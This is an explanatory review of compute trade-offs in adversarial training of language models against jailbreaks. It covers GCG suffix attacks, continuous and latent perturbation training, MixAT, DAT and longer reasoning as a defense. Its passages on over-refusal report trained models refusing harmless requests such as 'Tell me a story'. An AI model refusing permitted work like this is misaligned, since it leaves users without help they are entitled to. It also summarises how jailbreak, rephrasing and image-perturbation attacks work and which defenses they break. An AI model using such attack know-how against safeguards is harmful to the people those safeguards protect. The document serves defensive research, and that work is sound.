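Suppose the compute an attacker needs grows as the square root of defense compute, and a new training method reaches the same robustness with a hundredth of the compute. With any amount of compute, the defender can do 100 times as much training, so attacks take 10 times as much compute (√100). But the slope is still 0.5, and the attacker still gains whenever both sides double their compute. A steeper slope may bring no benefit at first and a much larger one later. This made-up example shows the compute an attacker needs under each kind of improvement.

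| Defense compute | Slope 0.5 | Slope 0.5, training 100 times cheaper | Slope 0.75, no saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32,000 |

More efficient training helps defenders less when the slope is low. At slope 0.25, training that needs 100 times less compute multiplies the compute an attack needs by only 3.2. Training on 20-token suffixes instead of 120-token ones also reduces compute by a constant factor, roughly halving the compute used for the search.

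To tell the two apart, researchers have to train with at least two compute budgets and run the attack until it reaches the same success rate against each model. Most studies of training methods that need less compute use only one.

### Where the compute goes in GCG training

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, an early GCG-based training method for chat models. Each training step uses 224 ordinary requests and 32 harmful ones with adversarial suffixes. R2D2 stores its suffixes and keeps improving them throughout training, so it needs only five GCG iterations per suffix at each step. Each iteration tests 512 candidates.

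In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) counted R2D2's forward and backward passes through the model. By their count, each training step uses 82,240 passes to improve the adversarial suffixes and 576 to train the model, so the suffix search accounts for more than 99% of the passes. He and colleagues found a similar split when they applied Howe and colleagues' procedure to classifiers, with training taking less than 3% of the FLOPs.

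The search needs so many passes because the gradient poorly predicts the effect of swapping a whole token, so GCG has to test hundreds of swaps.

### Perturbing the numbers inside the model

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the model works on. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) attacks these numbers directly. Because they can change by any amount, the attack doesn't need to test candidates and can follow the gradient in small steps, whose effects the gradient predicts well. Xhonneux and colleagues take ten steps per example, each with one forward and one backward pass.

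For a harmful request x, let E(x) be its embeddings, y a refusal and ŷ the harmful reply. The attack looks for the perturbation δ that makes the harmful reply most likely:

δ* = argmax log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

The limit ε keeps each token's embedding close to its original value. Leaving out the weights on the terms, the defender then adjusts the model's parameters to minimize

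−log p(y | E(x) + δ*) + log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ*) − log p(y′ | x′)

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third trains the model on an ordinary request x′ and its answer y′, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. R2D2 has a very similar objective but searches over suffixes instead of δ.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations in one of the model's hidden layers instead. This saves a little more compute, because the backward pass can stop at that layer.

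Perturbed embeddings rarely match any real token, so it isn't obvious that resisting them should help against text attacks. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation based on a linear attention model like the one behind the square-root rule for suffix length. They prove an upper bound on the model's error under a suffix attack, and the bound falls as the training limit ε grows. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between robustness to the two kinds of attack, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they used only four models. Their control experiment is more convincing, because fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model the same way but without the perturbations barely changed GCG's success rate.

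When a chatbot is hosted, only the defender can use this shortcut, because attackers can submit text but not embeddings. Attackers who have the weights can use it too. The continuous attack broke the adversarially trained models as well when the size of the perturbation was not limited.

### How large is the saving?

Xhonneux and colleagues compared R2D2 with CAT and its variant CAPO, which replaces training on ordinary requests with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The attack counts below follow from their batch sizes and step counts.

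| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to attack one example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Attacks during training | 64,000 | 6,240 | 23,040 |
| Passes in the whole run | 165.6 million | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| R2D2's total relative to this method | 1 | 708 | 300 |

The headline 299-fold saving is for CAPO. The same counts give a saving of about 708-fold for CAT, but only part of that comes from using an attack that needs less compute. If CAT kept its own schedule and used R2D2's GCG search, it would take 69 times as many passes. The remaining factor of about ten comes from R2D2's larger batches and longer training.

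Measured running times suggest a saving much smaller than 708-fold. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the 7-billion-parameter chat model Zephyr costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT. The R2D2 estimate uses the running time its creators reported, 16 hours on eight A100 processors. Xhonneux and colleagues timed a single R2D2 update at 26 minutes on one A100, which would mean the full run takes almost seven times as much processor time as its creators reported. The tenfold saving is therefore a better guide to what a developer would pay. At an attack–defense slope of 0.5, it would mean attacks need about three times as much compute, compared with 27 times for a 708-fold saving.

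Both calculations assume that the training that uses less compute protects equally well, and the evidence on this conflicts. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR, the attack that rewrites requests, succeeded against Zephyr on 10% of requests after continuous training (CAT) and 60% after R2D2. Dékány and colleagues tested released versions of both defenses and found the reverse, with 42.5% for CAT and 7.5% for R2D2. Each test used only 40 requests, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. PAIR's success depends on the models that write the attacks and judge the replies, so differences in setup could easily matter.

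He et al. made a cleaner comparison on classifiers, measuring all compute in FLOPs. On IMDB, latent training used about a fifth as much compute per training example as GCG training on Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-3B, and less than a twentieth on Llama-3.1-8B. GCG attacks also succeeded less often after latent training than after GCG training, with rates of 14% versus 19% on Pythia, 10% versus 35% on Qwen and 2% versus 58% on Llama. The GCG training ran for only four to seven rounds, so longer training might have narrowed these gaps.

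PasswordMatch gave the opposite result. GCG broke 92% of inputs to the undefended Pythia classifier, 88% after latent training and 4% after GCG training. If the log-odds line has slope 1, latent training multiplied the compute needed for the attack by about 1.6, and GCG training multiplied it by about 280. He and colleagues point out that PasswordMatch inputs have only 12 to 20 tokens, so a ten-token suffix is a large part of the text. They suggest that latent training transfers poorly to such suffixes, which would limit the benefit of its lower compute use.

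Defenders also have much less compute left to save. In latent training, the attack takes about two-thirds of the compute, so eliminating that compute entirely would only cut the total to about a third. Xhonneux and colleagues achieved part of this saving by taking one gradient step in the attack instead of ten. On Gemma, one-step training reduced GCG's success rate from 70% to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% for ten-step training, although the one-step model lost slightly more of its general ability.

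He et al. ran the attack on a slimmed-down copy of the model and trained only a small add-on to the original. On average, this used 30% less compute than latent training, but GCG's success rate on Llama rose from 2% to 15%. At an attack–defense slope of 0.5, spending the saved compute on more training would raise the compute an attacker needs by about 19%, far too little to make up for that loss. The method is more attractive when memory is the constraint, because it used less than half as much memory as latent training.

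### Better training attacks at a similar price

More recent methods mostly keep the gradient steps, which take little compute, and change the text they start from. MixAT, from Dékány and colleagues, uses another language model to rephrase about half of the harmful requests with 40 persuasion strategies, then perturbs the embeddings of the rephrased requests. This covers attacks written in ordinary language, which CAT handles badly. A variant replaces some of the training examples with GCG suffixes.

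Dékány and colleagues tested each model with direct requests and six kinds of attack. In the table, a request counts as broken if any of these succeeded. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless requests that look dangerous, so a low score means the model refuses too much.

| Model | Training | Requests broken | XSTest requests answered | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 100% | 99% | |
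| | R2D2 | 77.5% | 34% | $192 |
| | CAT | 67.5% | 50% | $20 |
| | MixAT | 15% | 74% | $11 |
| | MixAT with GCG | 7.5% | 56% | $80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100% | 99% | |
| | CAT | 92.5% | 52% | $57 |
| | MixAT | 15% | 40% | $30 |
| | MixAT with GCG | 5% | 47% | $243 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 100% | 99% | |
| | CAT | 82.5% | 42% | $113 |
| | MixAT | 7.5% | 47% | $53 |

MixAT is far more robust than CAT. It also uses about half as much compute, largely because it trains for 300 steps instead of 760. Adding GCG examples gives much less robustness for the extra compute. On Qwen2.5-14B, it took eight times as much compute and reduced the share of requests on which attacks succeeded from 15% to 5%. If the log-odds of success rise with log attack compute at a slope of 1, attackers would need about 3.3 times as much compute to regain their earlier success rate, so an attacker who also used eight times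 as much would succeed more often than before.

When Dékány and colleagues generated all of MixAT's training attacks in advance against the original Llama-3-8B, attacks on the trained model succeeded for 52.5% of requests, compared with 25% when they generated new training attacks during training.

Hu and colleagues widened the range of starting prompts further. Their method, DAT, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They give it a harmful reply and have it write requests that could have led to that reply. For each of 100 harmful behaviors, they generated 1,000 requests, kept the 16 that worked best against the target model, and applied CAT to them. The quality of the requests mattered more than their number. A model trained on the single best request per behavior blocked the diffusion-written test attack 46% of the time, compared with 39%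 for a model trained on the 16 worst.

Most of DAT's lead over MixAT comes from results on that test attack, which uses the same technique that produced DAT's training data. The lead is therefore partly the usual benefit of training on the attack used in the test. Hu and colleagues gave every method the same number of parameter updates, but DAT also needed compute to write and score 100,000 requests.

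Defenders can also get more robustness from the same attacks by giving more weight in training to the examples on which the model does worst. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) make the weight grow exponentially with the loss, so at one setting an example whose loss is higher by 2 counts 7.4 times as much. The reweighting adds almost no compute. On Mistral-7B, it reduced the average attack success rate from 44% to 21% when added to CAPO and from 10% to under 6% when added to CAT. On Llama-3-8B, one version stopped every attack in the test but refused 14 of 40 simple harmless requests.

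### Refusals and the slope

Over-refusal makes it hard to tell how much robustness a chat model's defender has gained. For example, Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", apparently because its harmful training requests were phrased as commands. *CHASE* reports that its model similarly refuses fiction and role-play too often because so many jailbreaks use them.

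A defender can also trade usefulness for robustness without using more compute. Xhonneux and colleagues changed only the settings of CAPO and produced Gemma models that ranged from very robust but useless to slightly more capable than the original but easier to attack. If the amount of refusal could vary, a plot of attack compute against defense compute could therefore show almost any slope for a chat model. The classifier experiments avoid this problem because a spam filter has to choose one of two labels and can't refuse.

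In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained models to rank search results and rate chatbot replies. They trained against a combination of embedding perturbations, token swaps, simple typing errors and inserted text. This could protect the models better than training against a single attack, and it also improved their ordinary performance. The researchers found that weaker attacks can make a model look more robust than it is, so they used test attacks that could score up to 131,072 candidates, eight times as many as a 128-iteration GCG attack in the classifier experiments.

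The results for continuous and mixed training show how much compute these methods save, but they don't give a slope. They are mostly success rates at fixed attack settings after one training run per model. He and colleagues, who count FLOPs much as Howe and colleagues do, don't fit a slope either. Dékány and colleagues found that training costs grow roughly in proportion to model size, so a saving measured on a small model should be proportionally about as large on a bigger one. That finding doesn't show whether bigger models also learn more from each continuous attack. MixAT did better on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model than on the 14-billion one, but the difference is three requests out of 40.

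Hu and colleagues come closest to measuring an attack–defense slope. As they increased the number of different requests per behavior from 1 to 16, the success rate of the diffusion-written attack fell from 54% to 22%, which divides the odds of success by about four. The share of harmless requests answered stayed at about 40%. At a log-odds slope of 1, an attacker would need about four times as much compute to offset 16 times as many requests, so the attack–defense slope would be about 0.5. The comparison is rough because it counts requests instead of FLOPs and covers only one model size and a familiar attack. The results give no sign that wider training data makes the attack–defense slope steeper than 1.

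### Spending compute on each answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested longer reasoning as a defense in January 2025. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the OpenAI tests, in which the prompt told the model to ignore everything between two markers and the attacker placed adversarial text there. With longer reasoning, the success rates of several text attacks fell toward zero.

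On pictures altered to fool an earlier chatbot, the longest reasoning tested reduced the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's o1-v only from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues propose that extra reasoning helps only if the model can still follow its instructions on the attacked input, and that adversarial training gives it this ability.

They tested the idea on three versions of LLaVA (a chat model that accepts images) with different amounts of adversarial training. Each picture contained a written insult, and the attacker adjusted the pixels to make the model repeat it. They then added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps, averaged over two runs. A higher loss means the model is less likely to repeat the insult.

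| Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Moderate | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the most robust version. Similarly, longer reasoning brought little benefit to a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model at first, but it helped significantly after the researchers adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images.

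If this also holds for text, it is the best candidate here for a steeper slope. More adversarial training would then both protect the model directly and make its reasoning a better defense. So far the evidence comes from images, and it mostly concerns the attacker's loss rather than the compute needed to reach a fixed success rate.

Unlike adversarial training, reasoning uses the defender's compute on every query, including harmless ones. A thousand extra tokens take about 2,000N FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, that adds up to 0.1% of pretraining compute after about 54 million queries if the model was pretrained on all 18 trillion tokens of the Qwen2.5 data, or 32 million if it was trained on only the 10.5 trillion that Howe and colleagues estimate. A service with 100 million queries a day would reach 54 million in about 13 hours. If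 one query in 10,000 is an attack, the defender uses about 20 million × N FLOPs on extra reasoning per attack, six times what the attacker uses for a 128-iteration GCG search on a 100-token input.

Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to write something harmful before it reaches a safe answer. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning can increase the risk when attackers can see it. For illustration, if each 100 tokens of reasoning had a 0.5% chance of containing harmful details, the chance would be 5% over 1,000 tokens and 39% over 10,000. A hosted service can hide the reasoning, but anyone running an open-weight model can read it.
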